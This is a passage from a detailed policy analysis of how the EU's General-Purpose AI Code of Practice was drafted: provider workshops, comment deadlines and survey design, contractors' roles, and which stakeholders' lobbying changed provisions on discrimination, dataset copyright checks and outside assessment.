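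Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, was more cautious. He said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but that they could be problematic "from a political, democratic or representative point of view". The investigators' stronger point is that participants could not check whether a contractor had suppressed a question or slanted a summary. The investigators do not show that any contractor did so. Kroet (2025) reported on 4 June, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, that the two groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

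### The case for separate workshops

*The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024) makes the fullest legal case for giving providers more access. Padova and Thess, both lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, wrote it for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for technology companies. They start from the different roles that Article 56(3) gives providers and other stakeholders, and conclude that providers should have more opportunities to give input and that their input should carry more weight. The first conclusion follows fairly naturally from the text, but the second is harder to reconcile with Article 56(4), which does not rank the parties.

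They also give a practical reason. Only a few companies had built such models, and the AI Office, set up in May 2024, had yet to hire many of its planned 140 staff, so the drafters needed someone to tell them what was feasible. CSIS describes the provider workshops as a "fifth subgroup" for testing whether proposed measures could work. This seems to meet a real need. If a draft requires a certain test before every release, the drafters need to know how long the test takes and whether its results are reliable. A conversation is a better way to find out than Slido, because each answer suggests the next question.

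Padova and Thess also compare the AI code with the voluntary codes of conduct provided for in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Six years after the regulation entered into force, authorities had approved only two transnational codes and six national ones. Padova and Thess cite legal observers who link this to the cost and burden of the procedure. They warn that if drawing up the AI code was unattractive to providers, the companies might ignore it and rely on their own compliance methods.

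Trade secrets are a less convincing reason for the workshops. After the first draft, CCIA complained in *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, that some proposed disclosures would endanger confidential business information. Companies may need privacy to explain such a danger in detail, but in a workshop with some thirty developers, their competitors would hear any secret they discussed. The Chatham House rule would not help much, because it protects the speaker's identity but lets listeners use the information. Individual meetings or confidential written submissions would have been safer.

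CCIA also objected to the balance of the first round. It called the developers' 4% share of participants "highly problematic", arguing that developers knew the technology best and would have to apply the Code. It asked for them to be "better represented and heard". Google made the same comparison in January when it complained that others outweighed developers. CCIA's post does not mention the provider workshops, one of which had already been held. The complaint has some merit as applied to the working groups alone, since a handful of developers could not have voted a question into the top ten by themselves. But they had less need to, because they could put the question to the chairs directly.

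### The objections

The critics' better argument was that no other group had a meeting of the same kind with the chairs. They could make it while accepting that the chairs should talk to developers. Developers can say what a measure would cost them, but a downstream provider knows whether the documentation it receives is useful, and a picture agency knows whether crawlers respect its opt-outs. These are also questions of feasibility, and follow-up questions would have helped to answer them.

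Another weakness of a closed meeting of companies with similar interests is that nobody present has much reason to challenge a shared claim. Developers do compete, and one that already runs an expensive test may be happy to see its rivals required to do the same. But on most questions of cost, they would all benefit from a less demanding Code. The chairs could have invited a few independent evaluators or rightsholders to the relevant part of each workshop, though the companies would then have spoken somewhat less candidly.

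Because providers were free not to sign the Code, the AI Office had good reason to find out early what they could accept. But providers could also use claims about feasibility as a bargaining position. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke", a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, adding that the drafters wanted to concede just enough to secure signatures. This is one participant's guess about the drafters' motives. Still, when a provider calls a measure "unworkable", a chair has to work out whether the company cannot do it or would rather not.

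Separate workshops also added to an existing difference in resources. Civil society organisations often had only one or two people following the whole process, and the anonymous source at the AI governance non-profit said they felt "drowned out". The source also claimed, without giving figures, that the large technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. A company with a policy department could attend the extra meetings without giving up other work, while a small organisation would have struggled to staff even the same number of meetings.

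MediaLaws goes further and argues that the asymmetry calls the neutrality of the whole process into question. It also states that other stakeholders were never invited to workshops of their own, which is wrong for the final months. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs announced plans for additional workshops for civil society organisations and downstream industry, to allow "even more targeted interactions". By then the providers were about to hold their fourth round of workshops.

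## Deadlines and the handling of written comments, November 2024 to March 2025

Most participants never spoke in a working group, so written feedback was their main way to reach the chairs. The AI Office kept to its planned two weeks for comments in the first round and allowed more time in the second and third.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 |
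| Deadline for comments | 28 November, noon | 15 January 2025, noon | 30 March |
| Time to comment | 14 days | 27 days | 19 days |
| Full working days in that time | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Full working days before the first working group met | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Drafters' time from the deadline to the next text | 21 days | 55 days | 102 days |

The working-day counts exclude the days of publication and deadline. The count for the second draft is based on an office that closed from 24 December to 1 January. An office that stayed closed through Epiphany, on 6 January, had only eight working days. The 27 days for the second draft therefore included about as many working days as the 14 days in November.

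### Meetings and deadlines

The first draft came out on a Thursday, and meetings filled the following week. Participants then had three working days and a morning to finish their comments.

In January, the order was less sensible. The European Commission scheduled technical mitigation for Monday, transparency for Tuesday, risk assessment for Wednesday, governance for Thursday and copyright for Friday. Written comments were due at noon on Wednesday, so nobody could hear the chairs explain the governance or copyright measures before commenting on them in writing. Model providers, by contrast, had workshops the following week, after the written deadline had passed for everybody.

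A later deadline would have left the drafters only slightly less time. At the time, they expected to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February, at least 33 days after the January deadline. Moving the deadline to Monday 20 January would have shortened that period by five days and let participants attend every meeting before submitting written comments.

The third draft appeared about three weeks late. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the AI Office did not tell participants about the delay and then released the draft without notice. The Office had called its timeline tentative, but an organisation that had kept late February free for the work now had to find time in March. However, this round was better arranged, with the working groups, provider workshops and plenary all scheduled before the deadline, which the European Commission set for a Sunday.

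The AI Office was also preparing the template for the public summary of training content, separately from the Code, and gave participants interested in training data until 31 January to comment on its first ideas.

### What the survey asked

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs asked for comments through a form on Futurium, the Commission's online platform. The trade group ACT published its completed form, which is more than 60 pages long. For each measure and sub-measure, respondents could choose a rating, explain it, suggest improvements and propose a key performance indicator (KPI), a way to track whether a company was keeping its commitment. They could skip whatever did not interest them.

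Answers on transparency and copyright could be up to 2,000 characters, but most answers on governance were limited to 500, roughly 80 words. One of ACT's answers, on whether small companies should have to pay for independent audits, breaks off mid-sentence. ACT also entered much the same argument about audits under three sub-measures, since the form had a separate box for each. Respondents could attach a document of up to five pages, but the AI Office told them to repeat the document's content in the boxes if they wanted the chairs to engage with it.

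A more serious flaw was that respondents could not use the ratings to indicate whether they wanted a measure to be stricter or weaker. They could say only that it should be removed, needed substantial editing, needed light editing or was close to where it should be. A publisher who found a copyright measure too weak and a developer who found it too burdensome might both have asked for substantial editing. Their disagreement would be clear only from their written explanations, not from a tally of the ratings.

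The transparency part had five questions for model providers only. The AI Office asked them, for example, which of fifteen types of information would cost the most to supply and which they would rather not make public. This was reasonable, because only the model providers could answer these questions. But the same part did not ask downstream providers which of the fifteen types they most needed.

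For the second draft, the AI Office split the survey. It sent a short general form to each organisation's designated contact person, according to ACT's copy of the European Commission's form, and collected detailed comments through separate forms for the working groups. The limit rose to 3,000 characters. The split was an improvement for specialists in one subject, who no longer had to work through a single enormous questionnaire. The forms were still detailed, however. The transparency part of *WG 1* (2025), the form completed by COMMUNIA, an association that promotes the public domain, calls for a separate rating and comment on each of fifteen items of documentation.

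COMMUNIA commented on copyright but left the text boxes on transparency empty, which may reflect its interests rather than a lack of time. It was able to make serious legal arguments in the form. For example, it objected that a measure on "lawful access" to works went further than the EU copyright directive and would raise compliance costs.

All three of these published responses are time-stamped after the noon deadline. ACT filed 21 minutes late in November and almost five hours late in January. COMMUNIA filed at 19:55 on 15 January, two days before the working group discussed copyright. The survey system evidently still accepted answers, so the AI Office had either extended the deadline or chosen not to enforce it strictly. Three responses are too few to show how common late filing was, and someone who gave up at noon may not have known there was more time.

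### How many people replied

The chairs counted 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, as they reported in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Both figures are equal to about a third of the plenary. Approximate counts for individual forms emerged from the access-to-documents request of December 2025:

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
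|---|---|---|---|
| General form | 354 (a single form for everything) | 229 | 158 |
| Form for the working group on risk assessment | None | 150 | 107 |

If 336 is the number of all forms completed for the second draft, the figures are inconsistent, because these two forms alone total 379. The chairs probably counted each respondent once, however many forms they completed. In that case, at least 107 respondents skipped the general form and commented only on particular sections. The chairs may instead have counted only the working group forms, but then the three groups other than risk assessment would have received only 186 between them. That seems low, because one of those groups covered transparency and copyright, two of the most disputed subjects.

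Participation probably fell by only 5% between the first and second drafts. The drop from 354 to 229 general forms was mostly due to the new survey design. Participation fell much more in the third round, when participants submitted 31% fewer general forms and 29% fewer forms on risk assessment. If submissions of the other forms fell by a similar percentage, about 235 participants commented on the third draft.

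Lack of time cannot fully explain this, since the third round had more working days than either of the others. Participants may have been tired after three surveys in five months, and some may have been busy with other work when the draft arrived unannounced. The chairs had also simplified the text, which left fewer provisions to comment on. Some participants may have stayed silent because they were satisfied, and others because they no longer expected to change anything. The counts do not distinguish between these reasons. A breakdown by type of participant would at least show whether small organisations dropped out more often than companies.

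### Who read the comments

The AI Office's warning about attachments implies that the chairs themselves would read what respondents wrote in the boxes. After the first draft they had little time to do so, with 14 full working days between the deadline and the second draft, or 25 submissions a day. In those days the chairs, 13 unpaid experts, also presented their work to the AI Board and the European Parliament and wrote a new draft of more than 60 pages. They could divide the submissions by subject, but they clearly needed somebody to organise and condense them.

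Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, reported at the start of July 2024 that external consultants would manage the drafting process. The AI Office hired Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that these contractors reviewed or summarised the written comments.

ACT's forms partly support this account. The contact address at the end of both forms belongs to Intellera, so the firm at least helped to run the survey. The forms do not show who read the answers, or whether the chairs worked from full responses, summaries or both. Wavestone would not tell the two campaign groups what the contractors did, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not reply. The Commission's list of documents for the access request includes the contract and several reports on the work, which could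 settle these questions.

The ratings did not show whether a respondent wanted the text to be stronger or weaker, so whoever summarised the comments had to infer this from the explanations. Even an unbiased contractor could report that many respondents found a measure unclear but leave out that half of them wanted it to be stronger. The best safeguard would have been to let respondents see the summary and correct it.

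Participants instead received more general accounts. The chairs summarised the working group meetings for the plenary and described the main changes in the opening statement of each new draft. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they wrote that explaining their reasoning had been a priority. These explanations helped people understand the text but did not show what had become of a particular objection. Respondents also could not see whether others had made the same point, because the AI Office kept the responses confidential unless the respondents published them, as ACT and COMMUNIA did.

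The AI Office did plan to report to the working group on the feedback it had received on the training data template. The chairs could have done something similar for the Code without answering hundreds of people individually. They could have published a page on each disputed measure, listing the main objections and why they had accepted or rejected them, so that participants knew which arguments were still worth making.

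### What the second draft left out

In the second draft, the chairs wrote that "given the short timeframe" of three weeks, they had concentrated on clarifying the text, adding essential details and making the measures more proportionate. They said that if a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet", and that changes made in response to feedback might not survive into the final Code. They also described their review of the feedback as thorough, which is consistent with these caveats if they had gone through all the comments but put off acting on many of them.

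An organisation whose proposal was missing from the second draft could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or had not yet considered it. The safest course was to submit it again, and the chairs asked for comments on unchanged passages as well as new ones. But resubmitting took time that the organisation could have spent on new text, and it gave the drafters more to read.

The chairs also strongly encouraged comments on the key performance indicators (KPIs) in the second draft, and the AI Office asked respondents to rate them one by one. In the third draft, the chairs dropped all the KPIs and told participants not to expect any in the final Code. The comments may have contributed to that decision, but time spent suggesting better wording for the KPIs was probably wasted.

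### One policy officer and a policy department

A federation of authors' associations might have one policy officer, who must consult the members before commenting. In November, the officer would have Friday to read the draft before the meetings began. If the members needed a week to reply to a summary, the officer would have to get it to them by Wednesday 20 November, before the working groups had finished. The replies would arrive on the 27th, and the officer would have until noon the next day to reconcile them and complete the form. In December, the members would leave for the holidays a few days after the draft came out, and a week's consultation in January would take up most of the remaining time.

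A large company faces the same dates but can divide the work. Four specialists can each read the part they know, attend the matching working group and draft answers, while a colleague prepares for the provider workshop. The company still has to get its lawyers and managers to agree, which may take days. If the third draft arrives three weeks late, the company can assign someone else, while the federation's officer has to drop another file.

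The AI Office's rules reduced this difference somewhat. Each organisation could submit only one answer to a survey, and the character limits applied to everyone, so a company could not overwhelm the chairs with long submissions. Its trade associations could send their own responses, but so could the federation's members if they had been admitted to the plenary. The federation's main disadvantage was that one person had to do all its work, one task at a time, so short deadlines and badly timed meetings caused more problems for it than for the company.

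### The statutory deadline

The AI Office's best defence is that the AI Act set the end date, requiring the Code by 2 May 2025, three months before the providers' duties would apply. The Office had planned nine months for the process, but only seven remained after the kick-off plenary, and it had to fit three drafts into them.

Under such a deadline, giving participants more time to comment left the chairs less time to revise. Between the publication of the first draft and the end of March, participants had 60 days to comment and the chairs had 76 days to revise. Both had reason to want more time, and the chairs wrote in the second and third drafts that they would need more for consultation and deliberation. The Office could have saved time by planning two drafts instead of three, but participants would have had one fewer chance to comment.

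The Commission published the Code 69 days after the statutory date. The AI Office could not openly plan to miss a legal deadline, so it would be unfair to conclude that it could have added those days to the comment periods from the start. Once the third draft was late, the Office did not shorten the comment period to catch up, although its original offer of two weeks would have allowed this. But the deadline does not explain why two working groups met after written comments were due, or why respondents could not say whether they wanted a measure to be stricter or weaker.

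## Whose comments changed the text, from the first draft to the last

The AI Office did not tell participants what happened to their individual comments. But the drafts and some of the submissions are public, so anyone can compare the changes in each draft with what companies, campaigners and rightsholders had asked for. The three provisions in this table changed in different directions.

| Version | Discrimination | Datasets from third parties | Outside assessment before release |
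|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Last on the list of systemic risks | Copyright due diligence | A commitment with little detail on who could assess |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Due diligence, with assurances from the supplier and sample checks | For some risks, under certain conditions |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list for "potential consideration" | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | For all identified systemic risks, with exceptions |
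| Final Code, July 2025 | Not one of the four specified risks, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights | No separate measure | Still required, with exceptions |

### The chairs' own explanations

The best evidence of influence comes from short notes that the chairs added to many commitments in the second and third drafts, explaining what they had changed and why. They named no organisations and often referred only to "stakeholders", but in some notes they attributed an objection to model providers.

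One such note concerns public transparency. Providers had complained that publishing a safety report on each of the most advanced models was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In the second draft, as published by the European Commission, the chairs responded by letting companies redact sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do society little good. They also accepted shorter documents, such as the model cards that developers typically issue with a new model. In the third draft, they required companies to publish only where necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The chairs said they made this change to align the text more closely with the AI Act and did not mention who had asked for it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, complained that the text was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU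 AI Act".

Providers also feared that sending a safety report to the AI Office might come to mean asking permission to release the model. In the second draft, the chairs specified that the report was due at release, not before. In the third, they dropped a separate check on whether a company was following its own safety framework, and required reviews of the framework every year instead of every six months, unless something important changed. They wrote that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" thought the earlier version required too much paperwork.

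These notes show that feedback from providers changed the text, and they are credible because independent experts had little reason to exaggerate how far they had accommodated the companies. The notes do not show that the changes came from the workshops, since providers could also have raised the same points in the written survey, like everybody else.

Some of the notes describe changes that companies are unlikely to have requested. For example, a "variety of stakeholders" wanted the Code to restate the main protections for whistleblowers, and the chairs added them to the second draft. For the part on systemic risk, the chairs said they generally looked for compromises between many stakeholders, "including providers and civil society". They also listed principles, such as proportionality and consistency with the AI Act, but did not explain how they chose when two groups asked for opposite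 things.

### Discrimination and other fundamental rights

In the first draft, the chairs listed "large-scale illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk. CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels-based digital rights organisation, wanted them to delete both adjectives. It argued that "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect small minorities, whom the right against discrimination exists to protect. It also argued that "illegal" might lead companies to test for too little, because it was not yet entirely clear how discrimination law applied to these models.

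CDT Europe also asked the chairs to add invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent to the list. It thought the list was in the wrong order. It wrote that researchers had already documented bias in existing models, while there was little evidence that models made weapons attacks or a loss of human control more likely.

CDT Europe got part of what it wanted. In the second draft, the chairs kept both adjectives but explained the discrimination risk with examples, such as models used in automated decisions that greatly affect people's lives. Signatories had to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of human oversight. The chairs also named privacy and sexual abuse images, but on a list of risks that signatories only had to consider. A note excluded lawful expression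 from the discrimination risk, which fits CDT Europe's separate request for explicit protection of free speech.

Google and Microsoft then argued, in confidential papers for national governments, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move to the weaker list. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw the papers and concluded from the identical wording that the companies had coordinated. The companies may have done so directly, or both may have copied a trade association's text. In either case, they did not arrive at the argument independently.

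In the third draft, the chairs did what Google and Microsoft had asked. They moved non-discrimination from the mandatory list to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", alongside privacy and freedom of expression, and kept the other four risks mandatory. According to the text published by the European Commission, a company had to select a risk from this appendix only if the model could reasonably be foreseen to pose it and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. "But what is foreseeable?" asked Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, who pointed out that providers would decide this for themselves.

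Companies still had to document their selection of systemic risks in the report to the AI Office and treat discriminatory bias as a possible source of the risks they selected. But a company that left discrimination out of its selection did not have to measure it as a systemic risk, set an acceptable level for it or have outsiders test for it.

The chairs gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which is part of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. They also thought some of the dropped risks were serious but "better addressed" through other parts of the Act or other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. These are reasonable arguments. Even a small, outdated model can rank job applicants unfairly, whereas only a very capable one could give real help with designing a pathogen.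 The AI Act also has separate rules for the hiring software itself.

However, both arguments were available in December. In the second draft, the chairs wrote that they had chosen all five risks using the Act's definition, including the link to high-impact capabilities, and the other laws already existed. Overlap with other rules also did not disqualify every risk. Manipulation stayed on the mandatory list, even though the chairs explained it in the third draft partly by reference to techniques that the AI Act prohibits. The chairs evidently changed their minds about discrimination within three months, and they do not say in their note what persuaded them.

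CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also disputes the legal reasoning. It argues that a model many companies build on can spread an existing bias much further than any single product could, and that the Act's preamble refers to international approaches that count harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. The argument is good because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers effects on fundamental rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain". But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the chairs could have read it either way in good faith.

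In the final Safety and Security chapter, discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, which still has four specified risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the chairs changed how companies must look for other risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to go through the types of risk in an appendix and write down any that their model might cause on a systemic scale. They then analyse the nature and sources of these risks and decide which are systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) confirms that the types include risks to fundamental rights.

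The test of reasonable foreseeability no longer appears in this measure. A company can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, but it must first consider risks to fundamental rights. It must also consider serious incidents and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel, so it cannot rely only on its own view of the risks.

This change plausibly resulted from protests by civil society groups and eight current and former members of the European Parliament against the optional list in the third draft, and the industry papers quoted in this section contain no request for a stricter procedure. The change was a smaller gain than putting discrimination back on the mandatory list would have been, but it covers privacy and other fundamental rights that were never on that list.

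### Copyright checks on other people's datasets

Besides collecting training data themselves, developers buy datasets or download collections that others have put together, possibly without the authors' permission. In a paper for a Swedish ministry, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter for the Code's success.

Under the second draft, a developer that acquired a private dataset had to carry out "copyright due diligence". It had to make reasonable efforts to get assurances from the supplier about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access to them and compliance with the exceptions in EU law. It also had to check whether the assurances were plausible. Where they were insufficient, as with many public datasets, the developer had to look at the dataset's description and at random samples, though it did not have to check every work.

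Google and Microsoft wrote that the copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would "reverse the burden of proof". This was exaggerated. The chairs did suggest keeping records of the assurances and checks, but a voluntary code cannot by itself change who has to prove what in a copyright lawsuit. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, more modestly warns that unclear due diligence creates a liability risk. It recommends limiting due diligence to "reasonable efforts", a phrase already in the measure's heading.

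In the third draft, the chairs dropped the term "due diligence". A developer that used material from others without the rightsholders' authorisation had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected it had obeyed robots.txt. The developer could do this by reading the supplier's website or asking for information.

This change narrowed what the developer had to find out. Corporate Europe Observatory describes it as a change from due diligence to "reasonable efforts", but reasonable efforts had been the standard all along. Under the second draft, a developer without good assurances about a public collection of pirated books would have looked at a sample and probably noticed recent bestsellers. Under the third, it only had to ask about the behaviour of crawlers, and if people had scanned the books by hand, there would have been no crawler to ask about. Open Future,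 a non-profit that works on digital policy, warned that the downloading of pirated books could fall outside the Code.

The texts do not support another of the campaigners' claims, that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model was replaced by a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. In the third draft, the chairs kept the ban but exempted open-source models from it. They did weaken a separate measure against models that memorise and reproduce training works. It changed from "best efforts" to prevent this to "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk, and now applied only where the model repeatedly produced infringing output.

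COMMUNIA, a civil society organisation, also wanted weaker copyright rules. Like technology companies, it objected to the measure on lawful access to protected works. The chairs replaced this measure with a narrower duty not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers when crawling. Someone who read only the lobby papers or only COMMUNIA's form would credit the change to one side and miss the other's objection.

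In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, also welcomed the general direction of the copyright measures. It wrote that smaller developers benefit from clear rules they can follow without a large legal department. But it found parts of the copyright section too burdensome for open developers, and complained that the chairs had removed explicit exemptions for small companies.

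Nina George, honorary president of the European Writers' Council, said authors needed a title-by-title list of the works used in training, because without one they could neither file complaints nor check whether companies respected their opt-outs. The chairs did not add this requirement to the third draft. They made one improvement for rightsholders by explicitly allowing the societies that collect royalties on authors' behalf to submit complaints. But complaints now had to be about breaches of the Code's copyright commitments, rather than directly about the unauthorised use of a work.

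The final Copyright chapter has no measure on third-party datasets. Developers still need a copyright policy under Article 53 of the AI Act, but signatories do not commit to any particular check on data they get from others. Dropping the measure goes further than the German lobby paper's recommendation of "reasonable efforts". Rightsholders got less on this point than any of the three drafts had offered.

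### Outside assessment before release

The chairs moved closer to industry's critics on outside assessment. After the first draft, some respondents asked for stricter rules on independent testing, while others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified assessors and that compulsory assessment could become a system of prior approval. Other stakeholders insisted on mandatory tests before release.

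As a compromise, the chairs' second draft required an outside assessment of a risk if the company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The chairs told providers they could still disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

The German lobby paper attacked even this compromise, claiming that mandatory third-party assessments contradict the Act's risk-based approach and may expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Industry wanted the assessments to be voluntary, but in the third draft the chairs required them for every systemic risk that a company identified, unless the model was derived from a safe one or was at least as safe as one already on the market. A company could not claim the exception for similar safety, for example, if its model had new capabilities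 or scored higher than the older model on relevant tests.

Providers got concessions as well. The chairs postponed the requirement to November 2025 and let companies refuse assessors who would not agree to protect confidential information. A company that found no qualified assessor could go ahead without one if it accounted for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

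The third draft offered more to researchers who study models after release. Companies were to give them free credits for using the models and, under stricter conditions, access to versions without some of the safeguards. The chairs also set a 30-day maximum on how long a company could ask researchers to wait before publishing their findings, except where publication would significantly increase systemic risk. The second draft had suggested a 60-day notification period as part of an indicator.

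Appendix 3.5 of the final chapter published by the European Commission still requires independent evaluation, again with exceptions. Supporters of outside testing therefore won on the principle, but it is hard to say which of them influenced the text, because the chairs did not name the groups that had asked for stricter rules. Some of the chairs were also AI safety researchers and may have favoured independent testing before anyone wrote to them.

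The success also helped organisations concerned with discrimination less than those concerned with cyberattacks. In the third draft, assessors had to test only for risks that the company had identified, as a joint letter published by CDT (2025) pointed out. When the chairs took discrimination off the mandatory list, they also removed the guarantee that outside assessors would test for it.

### Requests from industry that failed

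The companies did not think they were getting what they wanted. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft argued that the requirements went beyond the AI Act. These complaints do not refute the claim that the companies influenced the text, because a company can win many changes and still want more. But some of industry's requests clearly failed.

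The chairs' changes matched only some of the German lobby paper's positions. The paper criticises the key performance indicators for creating perverse incentives, and the chairs deleted all the indicators. It also objects to drafting reports every six months, and the chairs relaxed the schedule. But they extended the outside assessments that it opposes. The paper also recommends requiring companies to make only reasonable efforts to respect opt-outs. In the third draft, the chairs kept the stricter "best efforts" standard for opt-outs expressed by means other than robots.txt, although they narrowed the range of technical formats that companies had to recognise.

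Hugging Face is an even better test of whether access was enough to change the text, because it was reportedly invited to the provider workshops. It had objected to the choice of mandatory risks since the first draft. After the third draft, it asked the chairs to move weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control to the optional list, at least until the next review of the Code. It argued that scientists had not agreed on how to measure these risks, so small developers of open models could not prove they had been careful. The chairs kept all three mandatory in the final Code.

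In December, CDT Europe had also questioned whether several of these risks deserved so much attention. A model provider and a digital rights organisation had therefore made similar criticisms without persuading the chairs. Hugging Face also wanted more public disclosure than the third draft required, which put it closer to CAIDP than to the larger technology companies. Model providers thus wanted different things, and an invitation to the workshops did not guarantee that the chairs would accept a company's proposals.

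### Other explanations for the same changes

When the chairs make a change that a company asked for, the request may have caused it, or the chairs may have reached the same conclusion on their own. For example, when the chairs deleted the performance indicators, they wrote that some were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without achieving its purpose. The German lobby paper contains much the same objection. But anyone who has worked with targets could have thought of it, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the chairs took it from industry.

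The request about discrimination is stronger evidence. It was specific, the companies apparently made it between the second and third drafts, and the chairs' stated reasons do not explain why they changed their minds then. The request, or the same argument from other providers, probably contributed to the decision. Even if it did, that would not show that the provider workshops gave the companies their advantage, because Google and Microsoft had made the request in papers for national governments. Civil society groups could have lobbied those governments too, though few had the staff to do so in many capitals.

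Political pressure grew during the same weeks. At a Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. Commissioner Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". President Trump threatened tariffs over European taxes and fines on technology companies. The chairs may have felt that a long list of obligations would no longer survive, whatever the companies said in workshops.

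This pressure is difficult to separate from lobbying, however. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Virkkunen made the promise a week after Meta and Google criticised the Code. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. Such a public threat could influence the AI Office and the chairs even if no provider attended a workshop.

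Euronews (2025) reported at the end of April, seven weeks after the third draft, that the US mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter against the Code. The letter therefore cannot explain the removal of discrimination from the mandatory list, though it might have affected the final text. Pressure to deregulate also cannot account for every change. The chairs extended outside assessment in March and tightened the search for fundamental rights risks by July, while the American and corporate campaigns were still under way.

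### Evidence that could settle the question

The chairs' dated working drafts would be particularly useful because they could show when the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list. If the move came before Google and Microsoft wrote their papers, the papers could not have caused it. If it came a few days after a provider workshop, the workshop would be a more likely cause. Minutes of the January workshops might show whether anyone raised the subject there and whether the chairs had a counterargument.

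The AI Office's legal advice matters too, because the Office took positions on the Code's content as well as organising meetings. In a box in the second draft, it wrote that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign the Code. It suggested that the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead. If the Office's lawyers then told the chairs that discrimination did not fit the legal definition, the decisive influence may have come from the Commission rather than from any participant. It would still be unclear whether the lawyers had thought of this themselves or had read it in a lobby paper.

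The 336 submissions on the second draft could show how many respondents wanted discrimination off the list, and who they were. If fifty academics had made the same request as two companies, accepting it would be weaker evidence of the companies' influence. Researchers could also use the submissions for a fairer test than a handful of conspicuous examples, by comparing how often the chairs accepted requests made only by providers with how often they accepted those made only by civil society or rightsholders. They would have to account for how much each request demanded, since it is easier to get a definition clarified than a risk added to the mandatory list. They could then check whether providers did better on subjects discussed in the workshops than on those they had raised only in writing.

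## Protests, a walk-out and a workshop for civil society, March to June 2025

Within about three weeks of the third draft, authors' federations, legislators, civil society groups and technology associations had all protested against it. Most objected to what the draft required of companies, and only some criticized how the AI Office and the chairs had consulted people. These complaints are different, because a fair process can produce a text that some participants hate. A weak copyright rule therefore does not by itself show that rightsholders had too little access.

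| Date in 2025 | Who complained | About the text | About the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Three federations of writers, translators and journalists | Weak rules on copyright and transparency | Hectic and opaque, with authors' feedback ignored |
| 25 March | Negotiators of the AI Act | Risks to fundamental rights became optional | Nothing in the passages the press quoted |
| After 25 March | Sixteen civil society organisations and experts | The same, and risks to children | Pressure on the chairs to win signatures |
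| Week of 31 March | Twelve digital industry associations | Too much reporting | Nothing in the press summary |
| 2 April | Reporters Without Borders | No safeguards for reliable information | Too much influence for industry |
| 4 June | Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl | Not part of this complaint | Contractors' commercial ties |

### The letters

Three federations representing more than 550,000 writers, literary translators and journalists made the fullest complaint about procedure. *Not fit for purpose* (European Writers' Council, 2025), their open letter to Commissioner Virkkunen and the AI Board, called the consultation "increasingly hectic and still non-transparent". The chairs had introduced the third draft as the result of a collaborative effort by hundreds of participants. The federations objected that the drafting had not been collaborative with rightsholders at all.

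The federations also wrote that the draft "continues to ignore" their feedback, which is harder to assess. For example, they had repeatedly objected that robots.txt does not suit every kind of work and that not every author can use it, but the chairs still favoured it over other opt-outs. Because nobody answered individual comments, the federations could not tell whether the chairs had ignored the objection or had considered and rejected it.

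The federations overstated their legal position when they wrote that the AI Act expressly provided for their participation in the "drawing-up" of the Code. Article 56(3) uses that phrase for model providers and national authorities. Their better argument was that the copyright duties are meant to benefit authors, which also makes authors well placed to notice when a duty will not work. The federations pointed out, for instance, that the draft's piracy measure covered only commercially oriented sites, while most sites with pirated books claim to be non-commercial.

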